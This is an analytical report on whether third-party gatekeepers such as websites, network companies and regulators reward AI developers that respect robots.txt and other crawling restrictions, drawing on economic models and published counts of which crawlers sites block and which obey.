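# Whether third-party gatekeepers reward or punish the more careful AI developers

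## Who the gatekeepers are and what counts as careful

Companies that develop AI models depend on outsiders for things they cannot make themselves. Websites hold the text that models learn from and the pages that AI assistants look up. Network companies carry the requests for those pages and can block them. Governments and firms buy the finished models, and regulators decide what developers may do and what they must answer for. Some developers accept disadvantages they could avoid, for instance by staying away from a website that has asked them to. Outsiders offset part of that disadvantage if they favour developers that show restraint, but not if they treat all developers alike or favour the less careful ones.

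In August 2025, Cloudflare, a network company that filters website traffic and sells bot-blocking tools, reported a small test it ran after customers complained about Perplexity, an AI answer engine. In *Perplexity is using stealth, undeclared crawlers to evade website no-crawl directives*, its engineers Corral, Singhal and colleagues described buying several new domains that no search engine had indexed and placing on each a file that asked all automated visitors to stay out. They then asked ChatGPT and Perplexity questions about the sites. ChatGPT sent a program that identified itself as ChatGPT-User, which fetched the file and stopped there. Perplexity gave detailed answers about the pages' contents. Where sites blocked Perplexity's declared programs, the engineers saw further requests that were disguised as coming from an ordinary Chrome browser on a Mac and came from addresses outside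 Perplexity's published range.

Perplexity rejected the finding, according to iTnews' *Cloudflare and Perplexity slug it out over alleged AI bot block evasion*. It replied that Cloudflare had confused it with BrowserBase, an unrelated service that browses the web for AI agents, and that an assistant reading a page to answer someone's question is not a malicious scraper. The first argument disputes who sent the disguised traffic, but the second defends the fetching without denying it, so the central result probably stands that the same refusal that kept ChatGPT out did not stop Perplexity. Cloudflare later removed Perplexity from its list of verified bots and wrote rules to catch the disguised requests, but this penalty followed only because someone had investigated.

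Wherever an outsider can refuse AI developers something, we can ask whether showing restraint leaves a developer better off, worse off, or no different.

### Four kinds of gatekeeper

A gatekeeper is an outside party that can grant or refuse a developer something it needs. Websites, from newspapers to one-person blogs, are the most numerous kind, and their reasons for refusing often have little to do with how any one developer behaves. *The Wall Street Journal joins a growing list of publishers disallowing bots* (Deck, 2026) cites an index from the analytics company Known Agents in which bots made up about 34% of pageviews across more than 5,000 randomly selected sites. Publishers said they wanted to reduce the load on their servers, slow scrapers down, or get AI companies to negotiate. A site with those aims has no particular reason to check which developers' bots behave better.

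Network companies such as Cloudflare and Akamai filter traffic between many websites and their visitors, so a single decision by one of these companies can have wide effects. Lee and Becker's *Your site, your rules* reports that more than 20% of web domains sit behind Cloudflare and calls the loss of trusted status there "a deterrent with teeth".

Buyers are the government agencies and companies that pay for models. They can value or resent a developer's limits on use, and the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic was over such limits. Regulators grant permission, impose duties and sometimes reduce liability. They can also turn a courtesy into a commitment. *What the New AI Training Opt-Out Really Means* (Cooper, 2026) explains, for example, that signatories of the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI promise to respect the machine-readable preferences that websites publish.

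### What counts as careful

A careful developer accepts a disadvantage it could avoid. The term is descriptive, so someone can call a restraint careful and still think it pointless or even harmful.

Careful conduct takes three forms. The first is restraint in collecting data, which is the form that websites and network companies see. Corral and colleagues ask crawler operators to identify themselves honestly, state a purpose, use a separate program for each activity, and follow a site's crawler instructions and rate limits. A developer that does this collects fewer pages. The second is limiting how customers use a model, which reduces sales. The third is safety precautions and disclosure, such as testing a model before release and publishing the results. These take time, and they also give critics and regulators material that they don't get from a competitor that stays silent.

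A developer can be careful in one way and careless in another, or can fall short of its own promises. Anthropic presents its crawling rules as part of a mission to build safe and reliable systems, and tells site owners that its bots won't crawl where they refuse permission. Reddit's complaint in its lawsuit against the company, as quoted in PPC Land's *AI agents caught masquerading as humans to bypass website defenses*, alleges that Anthropic's bots visited Reddit more than 100,000 times after the company had said that Reddit was on its block list. If the allegation is true, a gatekeeper that judged Anthropic by its safety work would have misjudged its crawling.

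Developers' conduct also changes. OpenAI stopped at the notice in Cloudflare's 2025 test, but it no longer promises to. PPC Land's *OpenAI revises ChatGPT crawler documentation with significant policy changes* reports that OpenAI has since deleted the wording that said ChatGPT-User followed websites' robots.txt files. Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Says Robots.txt May Not Apply To ChatGPT’s Fetch Bot* cites data for the first half of 2026 from TollBit, which tracks bot traffic. In that data, ChatGPT-User reached forbidden pages on more sites than any other AI bot in the comparison. So "careful" has to describe a particular practice at a particular time, and a gatekeeper that wants to reward it has to keep checking.

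### Four patterns of treatment

Under uniform treatment, a gatekeeper applies the same restriction to developers whatever their conduct. A site that asks every bot to leave does this.

Under conduct-based treatment, access or leniency depends on how the developer behaves. Cloudflare attempts this with its "Verified" label, which requires an operator to show that it represents itself honestly and does not abuse its access.

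Gatekeepers can also decide on other grounds, most often payment or the crawler's purpose. Since May 2026 Dow Jones, the publisher of *The Wall Street Journal*, has disallowed all bots except those on an allowlist. Deck counted more than 60 names on the *Journal*'s list, including search engines and three OpenAI bots. OpenAI has a licensing deal worth over $250 million with News Corp, Dow Jones's parent company. Other sites admit crawlers that bring readers and refuse those that collect training data.

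Paying for a licence is an imperfect sign of care. Robert Thomson, who runs News Corp, treats it as a sign of good conduct, saying that "principled companies want to have an agreement". He is partly right, because a developer that pays for text it might have scraped has accepted an avoidable cost. But a small developer that obeys every refusal and cannot afford a licence is left off the allowlist along with the scrapers, so the allowlist rewards care only when it includes payment.

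Finally, treatment can be inverted, so that careful developers fare worse than careless ones. Few gatekeepers would choose this as a policy, but it tends to happen when only some developers obey a uniform rule. In Cloudflare's test, the rule on the new domains was the same for every developer, and the one that respected it got less. Results can therefore follow a different pattern from the rules, and a developer deciding how to behave will care about the results.

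### How a crawler gives its name

Much of this depends on how websites recognise and refuse bots. A crawler is a program that fetches web pages automatically. Each request it sends can include a User-Agent header, a line of text that states what the sender is. The header for OpenAI's training crawler looks much like a browser's, except that it also contains "GPTBot/1.4" and the address of a page about the bot. Perplexity's declared fetcher includes a similar marker, but the disguised requests in Cloudflare's test did not.

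The header doesn't prove who sent a request. A scraper can omit the marker and pass for a person with a browser, or it can use the name of somebody else's crawler. Operators that want sites to recognise their bots therefore offer further evidence, which makes the bots easier to admit and equally easier to refuse. OpenAI publishes the IP addresses each of its bots uses. Site owners can verify a Google crawler by its source address and the hostname registered for that address. ChatGPT's agent signs its requests using a proposed standard, Web Bot Auth.

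### The robots.txt file

The file in Cloudflare's test was a robots.txt file, in which a site asks crawlers to stay out of some or all of its pages. Martijn Koster devised the method in 1994, and the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops the internet's technical standards, published a formal version in September 2022. Koster, Illyes and colleagues, in *RFC 9309*, specify that the file sits at the top level of a site and consists of groups, each of which names one or more crawlers and then gives rules for them. A complete file can be four lines long:

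```
User-agent: GPTBot
Disallow: /
User-agent: *
Disallow: /drafts/
```

The file is a request that GPTBot fetch nothing and that all other crawlers stay out of the drafts folder only. The single slash covers the whole site because every path begins with one. The asterisk stands for any crawler that the file does not name. A crawler follows the group that names it, and follows the asterisk group only if no group does. If two rules conflict, the one with the longer, more specific path applies, and "Allow" applies in a tie. OpenAI's search crawler, OAI-SearchBot, may therefore read everything except the drafts, although GPTBot also belongs to OpenAI.

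The file cannot block a crawler. Koster and colleagues state that the rules are "not a form of access authorization", and they warn that listing a path makes it public, so scrapers can also use the line about drafts to find them. The first two lines can work only against a developer that has named its crawler and publicly identified it. The asterisk covers more crawlers, but it works only on those whose operators have them read and obey the file.

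Plagiarism Today's *Why I’m Giving Up on Blocking AI Bots (For Now)* (2026) reports that the site's owner used robots.txt to refuse AI bots, both on the site's own server and through the network company in front of it, but still found the site's content in every major AI company's tools. Models keep what they learned before a site refused them, and Press Gazette's *Third party scrapers are stealing publisher content to order for AI companies* describes intermediaries that copy pages for others, so the discovery does not prove that each company ignored the refusal. The owner could not tell whether a company had ignored the refusal or got the content another way, and so stopped refusing any of them. This also treats all developers alike, so a developer that had kept away gains no advantage over the others.

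### Edge blocking

A site can also use edge blocking, which refuses crawlers outright, whereas robots.txt only asks them to stay away. The site's own server, or the network company in front of it, answers an unwanted request with an error or with a test that a human visitor can pass. *Complete Reference On Allowing & Blocking LLM Crawlers* (Fox, 2026) recommends one such error, code 403, for bots that fetch pages on a user's behalf, because most of them ignore robots.txt. Edge blocking works independently of robots.txt. *AI Crawler Access for AEO and GEO* (Mehri, Ebadi and colleagues, 2026) points out that a firewall can refuse a crawler that the file allows, or let in one that it forbids.

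The simplest edge rule checks the User-Agent header for a name, so it has the same bias as the file and catches only the crawlers that identify themselves. To catch the others, a network company has to infer from the traffic what the sender is hiding. Cloudflare combined machine learning with network signals to identify the disguised requests it attributed to Perplexity. Such inference can go wrong, as Perplexity complained it had. It also has limits, since few of the available measures are designed to resist a determined scraper with ample resources (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2025).

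Blocking a crawler at the network edge can undermine robots.txt. Under RFC 9309, a crawler that requests the file and receives a 400-range error, such as a 403 refusal, may treat the site as having no restrictions. Anthropic warns site owners that blocking its bots' IP addresses may not work as a lasting opt-out, because the bots then cannot read the file. To refuse a compliant crawler reliably, a site therefore has to let it read robots.txt.

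### Kinds of crawler

Developers send out bots for different purposes. A training crawler collects pages from which a model will learn. A search crawler collects them for an index, which a search engine or assistant consults later and which can send readers back to the site. A user-triggered fetcher gets a page because a person has just asked an assistant something. A mixed-use crawler gathers pages for both search and training. The companies' own documents, together with the classification by Mehri and colleagues, give these names:

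| Operator | Training | Search | Fetching for a user |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPTBot | OAI-SearchBot | ChatGPT-User (robots.txt "may not apply") |
| Anthropic | ClaudeBot | Claude-SearchBot | Claude-User (obeys robots.txt) |
| Perplexity | None listed | PerplexityBot | Perplexity-User (generally ignores robots.txt) |
| Google | Googlebot | Googlebot | Separate fetchers |

The companies disagree in the right-hand column. OpenAI and Perplexity reason that a person asked for the page, so the program is closer to a browser than to a crawler, and nobody expects a browser to consult robots.txt. Site owners can answer that a browser brings them a reader, who may see an advertisement or subscribe, while an assistant may read the page and deliver only a summary. Anthropic's choice counts as careful whichever side is right, because the company gives up pages that its competitors are prepared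 to take.

Googlebot is the main example of a mixed-use crawler. A site can refuse some AI uses of its pages by naming Google-Extended in robots.txt, but Google explains that this is only a control word, and its existing crawlers make the visits either way. An edge block can act only on the visit, so a site that blocks Googlebot to keep its text out of training also drops out of Google's search results, which few sites can accept. Lee and Becker, who put Apple's and Microsoft's main crawlers in the same class, argue that the arrangement favours established search companies and tempts newcomers to evade blocks to catch up. They offer no evidence about the newcomers' motives, and combining crawls has an innocent use, since it spares sites duplicate visits. OpenAI may also use one crawl for both purposes where a site has allowed both. Still, when a developer separates its crawlers, sites can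 block the training crawler without losing search traffic, which they can't do when the crawlers are combined.

Letting sites refuse a use of their content, whichever crawler visits, would remove part of this difference. On October 30, 2026, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic announced support for a signal that does this for AI training. According to Rijo (2026), in *Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic back one AI training opt-out*, a site writes `__usage_ai-training` in place of a crawler's name, and the rules beneath it apply to training by every participating company. Anthropic has begun to recognise the signal, Microsoft will follow on February 1, 2027, Google plans to in early 2027, and OpenAI has given its timing as the coming months. The proposal is one engineer's draft with no formal standing at the IETF, and Cooper notes that it has no counterpart for search, although the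 two companies that hold nearly the whole search market support it. Site owners who use the signal don't have to list crawlers one by one, but compliance is voluntary, so it restrains the developers that have agreed to honour it and does not affect undeclared scrapers.

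## How uniform treatment changes the payoff to restraint

A developer that respects a website's refusal gives up pages that another developer may get by ignoring it. How much this matters depends on how often evasion works, what an evader risks, and whether anyone rewards the developer that complies. A small model with invented numbers can combine these factors. It covers only the collection of web pages, where the quantities are easiest to picture, but the same comparison applies to a developer that turns away customers or publishes unflattering test results.

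### The advantage of obeying

Let V be the value to a developer of all the content on the web, and p the share of that value on sites that refuse its crawlers. The other quantities are:

- d, the chance that edge blocking stops a crawler that ignores the refusal
- F, the legal and reputational cost a developer can expect from ignoring it
- r, the share of refused content that sites reopen to crawlers they know to be obedient
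- c, any further cost of care, such as running separate crawlers for separate purposes

Every developer can collect the open part of the web, worth (1 − p)V. One that obeys also gets whatever sites reopen to it, worth rpV, and pays c. One that ignores refusals gets a share 1 − d of the refused content, worth (1 − d)pV, and pays F. Subtract the evader's total from the obedient developer's and the open web cancels out. Obeying is then better than ignoring by

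pV[r − (1 − d)] + F − c

Suppose that V is 100, p is 0.17, d is 0.4 and F is 4. Care costs nothing extra and no site reopens anything, so c and r are both zero. Refusals cover content worth 17. The evader gets 60% of it, or 10.2, and pays 4, so it ends up 6.2 ahead of the developer that obeyed. The table compares this case with others, changing only the quantities shown.

| Case | Developer that obeys | Developer that ignores | Advantage of obeying |
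|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 83.0 | 89.2 | −6.2 |
| Better blocking (d = 0.9) | 83.0 | 80.7 | +2.3 |
| Half the refused content reopened (r = 0.5) | 91.5 | 89.2 | +2.3 |
| Fewer refusals (p = 0.05) | 95.0 | 94.0 | +1.0 |
| Perfect blocking, no other penalty, costly care (d = 1, F = 0, c = 2) | 81.0 | 83.0 | −2.0 |

Raising d by 0.5 has the same effect on the last column as raising r by 0.5, so reward and enforcement can substitute for each other. From the starting case, obeying becomes the better choice once d alone passes about 0.77, or once r alone passes about 0.37. Gatekeepers can make up for catching few evaders by favouring developers that obey, which is unnecessary if they catch nearly all evaders. However, better blocking pulls the careful developer's rival down but leaves the careful developer at 83, while reopened content lifts it to 91.5, which helps if it also competes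 with companies that no gatekeeper can block.

Uniform refusal therefore puts obedient developers at a disadvantage only where enforcement is weak. When blocking is perfect, every developer loses the same content, and the careful one trails by at most c, the amount it spent on care. That gap closes if F is at least as large as c. But a crawler that never gets in gives a site little to sue over, so F probably shrinks as d rises.

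The reward for respecting a refusal, as r represents it, is that the publisher lifts the refusal. A publisher that objects to AI training as such has no reason to do that, even for a well-behaved crawler. A high r is therefore plausible only where the site objected to something else, such as the load on its servers or a crawler that hid its identity. Sites that object to training itself would have to reward restraint in another way, perhaps by admitting the developer's search crawler. Otherwise, the incentive for restraint has to come entirely from blocking and legal risk.

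Some evidence suggests that crawlers respond to how much they lose by obeying a rule. In *Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives*, Kim, Bock and colleagues (2025) put three versions of the file on one busy university website, each for two weeks and each stricter than the last. Bots complied less as the instructions became stricter. This fits the formula, because a stricter file makes obedient bots give up more content, while robots.txt does nothing to stop bots that ignore it. The support is weak, though, because some bots may not recognise every kind of instruction.

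### Penalties that do not grow with the offence

The formula treats ignoring a refusal as a single act with a single penalty, but a developer can choose how far to go. It might exceed a site's rate limit, fetch closed pages under its own name, or disguise its crawler and copy everything. If a gatekeeper responds to all of these with the same ban, a developer that has done the mildest has no reason to stop there.

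Economists have studied this problem in criminal law. Offenders discount a punishment by the chance of escaping it, so a $1,000 fine with a one-in-ten chance of conviction deters roughly as much as a certain fine of $100, and raising the fine is cheaper than hiring police. In *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws*, Stigler (1970) asked why societies don't therefore impose enormous punishments. His answer was that heavy punishments for small offences destroy marginal deterrence, the extra discouragement an offender faces for doing something worse. A thief who would lose a hand for taking $5 may as well take $5,000.

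In the starting case, a crawler's developer chooses how much of the refused content to pursue, an amount x between 0 and 17, and gains 0.6x. If any breach brings the full loss of 4, its net payoff is 0.6x − 4. This is negative for small amounts and reaches zero at about x = 6.7, after which the developer can keep taking more without adding to the loss. So it either pursues nothing or pursues everything. It would have a reason to stop partway only if the loss rose by more than 0.6 with each unit pursued.

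Punishing the innocent has a similar effect. Stigler observed that convicting innocent people encourages crime because it narrows the difference in punishment between offending and not offending. If the public blames the whole industry for what a few firms do, an obedient developer might lose 3 when an evader loses 4. Evading then adds a loss of only 1, so the evader's lead grows from 6.2 to 9.2.

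Stigler also complained that enforcement agencies pursue many easy cases to improve their record, when they ought to pursue frequent violators and those who do the most damage. A site that blocks only the crawlers that state their names does much the same. Stigler preferred to treat punishment as a statistical problem in which the authorities estimate how inclined a person is to offend from a sample of behaviour, and the estimate improves as the record gets longer. Websites have fewer penalties to choose from than a state does, but they could still base them on a developer's record, slowing a crawler down after one breach and banning it after several.

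### How a low expectation confirms itself

A gatekeeper could want to reward care and still end up rewarding none. Coate and Loury (1993), in *Will Affirmative-Action Policies Eliminate Negative Stereotypes?*, show how this can happen between employers and workers. In their model, workers decide whether to make a costly investment, such as learning a skill, that qualifies them for a better job. Employers cannot see the investment. They see each worker's group and a noisy signal, such as a test result, and give the better job to workers whose signal meets a standard. The fewer qualified workers they expect in a group, the higher they set that group's standard.

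An equilibrium in this model is a belief that makes itself true. If employers believe that a share π of a group is qualified, they choose the standard s\*(π) that suits them best. A worker who faces a standard s gains β(s) by investing, which is the value of the better job multiplied by how much the investment raises the chance of getting it. Workers invest if their cost is below that gain, and G(β(s)) is the share of them for whom it is. The belief confirms itself when

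π = G(β(s\*(π)))

More than one value of π can satisfy this, so two groups of workers with identical abilities and costs can end up with different values of π.

Now put developers in the workers' position and a gatekeeper in the employers'. Say there are 100 developers, access is worth 80 to each, and their costs of being careful are spread evenly between 0 and 100. The gatekeeper can look up a developer's record. Careful developers always have a clean one. Careless developers get caught half the time, and the other half look just as clean as the careful. The gatekeeper gains 1 by admitting a careful developer and loses 1 by admitting a careless one. A pessimistic gatekeeper then reasons as follows:

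1. It believes that 10 of the 100 developers are careful.
2. It therefore expects 55 clean records, 10 from careful developers and 45 from careless ones that nobody caught. Admitting all 55 would mean a net loss of 35, so it refuses everybody.
3. Developers notice that a clean record earns nothing. Care still costs them something, so they stop taking it.
4. When the gatekeeper later investigates, it finds no careful developers. Its refusal was right, and its low opinion was, if anything, too generous.

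If the same gatekeeper had believed that 40 developers were careful, it would have expected 70 clean records, 40 of them from careful developers, and it would have admitted all 70. A careful developer would then get in for certain and a careless one half the time, which makes care worth 40. The 40 developers whose costs fall below that figure would take care, so the gatekeeper would again be right. Both sides do better than when nobody is careful. But if the gatekeeper believes that fewer than one third are careful, developers eventually stop taking care. Coate and Loury found that, under fairly general conditions, small errors of perception do not dislodge the belief that no one is qualified.

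The developers and their costs are the same in both outcomes, so a gatekeeper that concluded from its records that AI companies are careless by nature would be mistaking a result of its own policy for a fact about the companies.

A gatekeeper can recognize the trap and still be unable to escape it. In the model, a single employer cannot improve workers' incentives by changing its own standard, because workers do not know which employer they will meet. A blog that decides to admit obedient crawlers has the same problem, since no developer will change its practices for one blog. A network company that handles traffic for a fifth of the web's domains has much more influence. Coate and Loury mention that an employer dealing only with its own workers would, if it understood the situation, try different standards to test its beliefs. A large gatekeeper could do the same.

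Requiring gatekeepers to let more developers in would not reliably help. Coate and Loury modelled a rule that made employers promote two groups at equal rates. Sometimes the rule eliminated the stereotype. In other cases, employers complied by lowering the standard for the group they distrusted, so workers in that group had less reason to acquire a skill they could be promoted without. Carlin, Kidd and Pot (2007) tested this experimentally in *Some Experimental Evidence on the Coate and Loury Model of Affirmative Action*. Participants invested more than the pessimistic prediction implied, so the danger may be smaller than the theory suggests. Even so, the prospect of access gives a developer no reason to be careful if it would get that access anyway.

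Web crawling differs from the model in two ways that have opposite effects. A refused crawler may still get the pages, whereas workers who are passed over cannot promote themselves, so carelessness is more tempting than in the model. But developers visit the same sites for years, and a long record is much less noisy than one test.

### Why a site may refuse everyone anyway

Telling developers apart costs money, and sites that try will make mistakes. Over 40 days in early 2025, Kim and colleagues recorded 19,250 different User-Agent headers on 36 websites and could match only 405 to known bots. The rest included many people using browsers, but also bots with generic or missing names. A site that wants to judge crawlers by their conduct has to learn which ones exist and what each is for, and keep watching them. It can also blame the wrong company. Kim and colleagues traced some of the apparent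 disobedience of otherwise respectful bots to impostors using those bots' names.

The robots.txt file offers little help with any of this. *terms.txt* (2026), a proposal for a richer protocol, points out that sites are trying to use robots.txt as a licensing system, although it has no place for terms or a price.

In the example with 100 developers, admitting the 70 with clean records gained the gatekeeper 10. If checking those records cost it 12, it would do better to refuse everyone, even if it knew that 40 of the developers were careful. Unlike a small publisher, a network company can spread this cost over millions of sites.

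Sites may also refuse crawlers because they fear losing visitors. *terms.txt* cites a Pew Research Center study of 900 US adults' browsing in March 2025. They clicked an ordinary search result on 8% of visits when Google displayed an AI summary and on 15% when it did not, though Pew did not claim that the summaries caused the difference. *Towards an Agent-First Web* (2026) calls blocking rational and cites Cloudflare's figures from mid-2025, when Google's search crawler was fetching about 14 pages for every visitor it sent to a site, OpenAI's crawler about 1,700, and Anthropic's about 73,000. These ratios are more than a year old, but they show that respecting refusals may do little to win a crawler access. A publisher that cared only about visitors would have had reason to refuse Anthropic's crawler first, despite the company's promise to respect refusals.

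Publishers that each make a sensible choice can still do harm collectively. *When Search Eats the Web* (2026) models publishers that each keep their site open to a generative search engine's crawler or close it, whichever pays better. No publisher closes its site until the search engine extracts more than a certain amount. The best publishers then close first, because the alternatives, such as subscriptions, licences and a direct audience, pay in proportion to quality. As they do, the average quality of the pages that remain open falls. If real publishers behave this way, the sites that refuse crawlers will hold a larger share of the value than their number suggests.

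A larger p can in turn make developers less likely to obey refusals. With the other numbers from the starting case, obeying is the better choice only while p is below about 0.067. Each refusal adds to what an evader can take while the cost of evasion stays at 4, so a site that refuses everyone makes developers slightly less likely to respect other sites' refusals. This effect depends on F staying fixed, and it shrinks or disappears if every ignored site adds its own legal risk, because F then rises with p. The value of p also varies across types of site. Mehri and colleagues found training crawlers blocked on only 18 of 569 start-up websites, whereas about 75% of the news publishers in *Strategic Response of News Publishers to Generative AI* (2025) had blocked an OpenAI crawler at some point.

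Publishers do have a selfish reason to be more selective. Blocking protects their content, but *Strategic Response of News Publishers to Generative AI* notes that it may also make them less visible in AI tools and reduce visits to their sites. Some sites seem to have weighed this tradeoff. *terms.txt* reports that GPTBot is the AI crawler robots.txt files most often block by name, and also the one they most often allow by name.

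### Other motives and common standards

Some developers will show restraint even when the formula gives them no reason to, perhaps because their staff insist on it, their customers prefer it or their founders believe in it. In the starting case, a developer will obey if it values obedience for such reasons at more than 6.2. Companies do accept costs that no law imposes on them. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) counted 12 companies that published or updated a framework for managing the risks of advanced models during 2025, when most risk management was still voluntary. These companies may have acted from conviction, but they may also have been preparing for regulation, because a few jurisdictions had begun to turn such practices into legal requirements.

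So uniform treatment most affects developers who have only weak other reasons to be careful. Those with strong reasons tend to stay careful, which puts them at a disadvantage. OpenAI may have withdrawn its promise about ChatGPT-User because its other reasons for restraint were no longer strong enough, although the company explains its policy differently.

A different objection is that careful firms often gain from rules that apply to everyone. Suppose one developer spends 2 units on safety testing and its rival spends nothing. A law that required both to test would remove the careful developer's disadvantage. If the rival had to spend 5 units to reach the same level because it lacked experience, the careful developer would spend 3 units less than its rival.

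In *Quacks, Lemons and Licensing*, Leland (1979) gave a further reason why good firms might welcome a common minimum. When buyers cannot judge quality, they pay every seller a price that reflects the average. If four sellers offer products with qualities of 1, 2, 3 and 4, which cost 1, 2, 3 and 4 to supply, and buyers will pay 1.2 times the average quality, the price is 3. The best seller cannot cover its costs and leaves. The average drops, the price falls to 2.4, and the next best leaves. This continues until only the worst seller remains. If a regulator instead excludes the two worst at the start, the average of the other two is 3.5, the price is 4.2, and both can stay.

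Leland concluded that minimum standards raise welfare in a number of cases, and that an industry that sets its own will probably set them too high. According to a summary by the blog Healthcare Economist, the general version of the model shows that a low standard always helps when buyers know nothing about individual sellers, but a strict one may do more harm than good. Later work has been less favourable. Metzger, in a working paper for the US Federal Trade Commission, found that a standard may or may not be desirable and that some of Leland's conclusions fail under different assumptions about sellers' costs. *Regulation of charlatans in high skill professions* argues that a minimum standard reduces the supply of skilled people, while disclosure, which lets buyers tell sellers apart, increases it.

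A minimum quality standard can also reduce what a good reputation earns. A firm that wants to be known for quality must first sell good products at the price of poor ones, then recover the loss by charging a premium. Panzar and Savage (2011), in *Does a Minimum Quality Standard Always Reduce the Price of High Quality Products?*, explain that in Shapiro's 1983 model, a minimum standard raises the price of the poorest product on sale. That reduces the initial loss, and competition then reduces the premium. Building a reputation becomes cheaper, which helps newcomers more than firms that already have one. In Panzar and Savage's own model, some reputable firms cheat when their costs jump, and a standard can then raise or lower the price of high-quality products.

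Leland's argument supports a different policy from the one most websites follow. His standard applies to all sellers but excludes only those that fall below it, so a seller's conduct determines whether it is excluded. Telling every crawler to stay out is like excluding all four sellers. A site following Leland's approach would admit any crawler that identifies itself and keeps to a rate limit. It would also have to keep the others out, which brings back the problem of weak enforcement.

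A common standard can even reduce care if it is low and applies to the wrong company. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models a company that builds a general-purpose AI system and a second company that adapts it for a particular use. Suppose each company earns 1 for every unit of safety in the finished product and pays the square of the amount it adds. Without regulation, each adds 0.5, the product reaches 1.0, and each company earns 0.75. Now suppose a regulator requires the second company to deliver a product with at least 0.9 units of safety. The first company can add nothing, knowing that the second must make up the difference, and earn 0.9. The product's safety then falls from 1.0 to 0.9. Laufer and colleagues found that well-chosen minimums for both companies avoid this and can leave both better off, because each can rely on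 the other to do its part.

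## Which AI crawlers websites refuse

There is little sign that websites refuse AI crawlers less often for respecting robots.txt. This conclusion comes from comparing several groups' counts of which crawlers sites refuse with two groups' tests of which crawlers obey. A crawler's purpose predicts refusals much better than its record of obeying robots.txt does, and publishers that vet crawlers one at a time mostly consider whether a crawler will bring them money or readers.

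### Refusals by purpose

The latest large count is AnswerIndex's *Six days on, blocking barely moved and llms.txt is flat* (2026). On November 25, 2026, the project checked the robots.txt files of the top 10,000 sites on Tranco, a popularity ranking, for rules on 14 AI bots. Of the 6,368 sites with a readable file, between 14.3% and 17.8% refused any given training crawler, and at most 9.8% refused any given search crawler or user-triggered fetcher. Sites most often refused CCBot (17.8%), which belongs to Common Crawl, whose public archive of web pages many AI developers train on. OpenAI runs both GPTBot, which 16.8% of sites refused, and OAI-SearchBot, which had the lowest rate at 6.7%, so the ten-point gap between them can hardly reflect what sites think of OpenAI.

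Only 27 of the 6,317 sites that AnswerIndex could compare had changed how they treated any bot since its previous count, six days earlier. Fox News and the coding site CodePen had each started refusing exactly the eight training crawlers, and two other sites had stopped refusing the same eight. The people who wrote these rules seem to have treated all training crawlers alike, regardless of which company runs them.

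AnswerIndex first published higher figures, including 25.2% for GPTBot, because it counted 715 sites that returned an error instead of their robots.txt file as refusing every bot. It corrected this on November 29, since RFC 9309 lets a crawler treat such an error as meaning there are no restrictions. Some of the 715 probably do block AI crawlers at the network edge, so the corrected figures may understate how many sites refuse them overall.

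Other counts give different levels but a similar order. *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (2025) covers the top million sites in August and September 2025. Of these, 10.6% refused GPTBot, 9.1% refused ClaudeBot, 6.0% refused Perplexity's crawler and 4.0% refused Googlebot. If the sites that refuse Googlebot refuse every crawler, only about 2% of sites refused Perplexity's crawler but not Googlebot, compared with 6.6% for GPTBot.

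News publishers refuse AI crawlers far more often. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao, 2026) found that 60% of 3,179 reputable news sites refused at least one AI crawler in their robots.txt files, compared with 9.1% of 493 misinformation sites. More than half of the reputable sites refused GPTBot, and between 40% and 50% refused ClaudeBot, CCBot, ChatGPT-User and Google-Extended. A developer that obeys these refusals therefore loses much of the reliable news while keeping access to nearly all the misinformation sites.

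At the other extreme, few start-ups refused AI crawlers in a sample of companies backed by the investor Y Combinator. Mehri and colleagues found that, of 569 sites, 18 refused a training crawler and three refused an AI search crawler. Fifteen of the 18 refused no AI search crawler. The researchers chose their method before reading the files on October 7, 2026, but recorded it only in their own repository. They released the results for each site with the names removed. They run a company that sells measurements of how visible businesses are in AI answers, so they have a commercial interest in start-ups paying attention to crawlers.

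Start-ups refused ByteDance's training crawler, Bytespider, more than any other. Fifteen sites refused it, 13 refused CCBot and 11 refused OpenAI's GPTBot. At least four sites therefore refused Bytespider but not GPTBot, as a site might if it cared whether crawlers obey its rules. But four sites are very few, and nearly as many sites refused CCBot, which has a good record, as refused Bytespider. Because 98 of the files mentioned GPTBot by name, obscurity doesn't explain its low number.

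Many sites that refuse training crawlers also refuse AI search crawlers. Atalaya AI's *We checked 751 popular sites in Mexico, the US and Canada* (2026) found that 59% of the Mexican sites that refused a training crawler also refused at least one AI search crawler. The share was 64% in its US sample and 47% in Canada. Popular sites seem more willing than start-ups to do without AI search. However, Atalaya AI also has a commercial interest, since it sells a tool that checks sites' crawler settings.

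### Tests of obedience

The two research tests of crawler obedience date from 2024 and early 2025, so their results may not describe how the same crawlers behave now.

Liu, Luo and colleagues (2025) set up two small websites for *Somesite I Used To Crawl*. One site's robots.txt file disallowed all crawlers, and the other's disallowed AI crawlers by name. The researchers linked to both sites from pages they controlled and waited from September 2024 to March 2025. Nine AI crawlers visited. Seven obeyed the files: Amazonbot, Applebot, CCBot, ClaudeBot, GPTBot, Meta-ExternalAgent and OAI-SearchBot. Bytespider fetched the file but ignored it. ChatGPT-User visited once without reading the file, although it had obeyed when the researchers asked ChatGPT to visit.

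Liu and colleagues also tested 23 crawlers that other companies ran for apps in ChatGPT's store. Twenty never fetched robots.txt, and only one fetched and respected it. Most large companies' crawlers obeyed robots.txt in this test, unlike most of those run by small companies working through an assistant.

Kim and colleagues instead changed the rules on a real university site and watched how the bots responded. They first asked bots to wait 30 seconds between requests, then asked most of them to keep to one folder, and finally asked them to stay out altogether. Eight bots, mostly from search engines and including Googlebot, were exempt from the last two rules. The researchers scored each bot from 0 to 1, roughly the share of its activity that followed the rule. Averaged over the categories of bot, the scores were 0.62 for the delay, 0.31 for the folder restriction and 0.26 for the full ban.

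That decline doesn't clearly show that AI crawlers obey less when they would lose more by obeying, because the averages also include search engines, link-preview tools and general scraping software. Crawlers that collect AI training data scored 0.56, 0.35 and 0.77, so they obeyed most when the site refused them completely. GPTBot, ClaudeBot, Amazonbot and ChatGPT-User all scored 1.00 under the complete refusal, meaning they requested only the robots.txt file. GPTBot had scored 0.31 when it was allowed into one folder. A complete refusal may be easier for crawlers to follow than a partial one.

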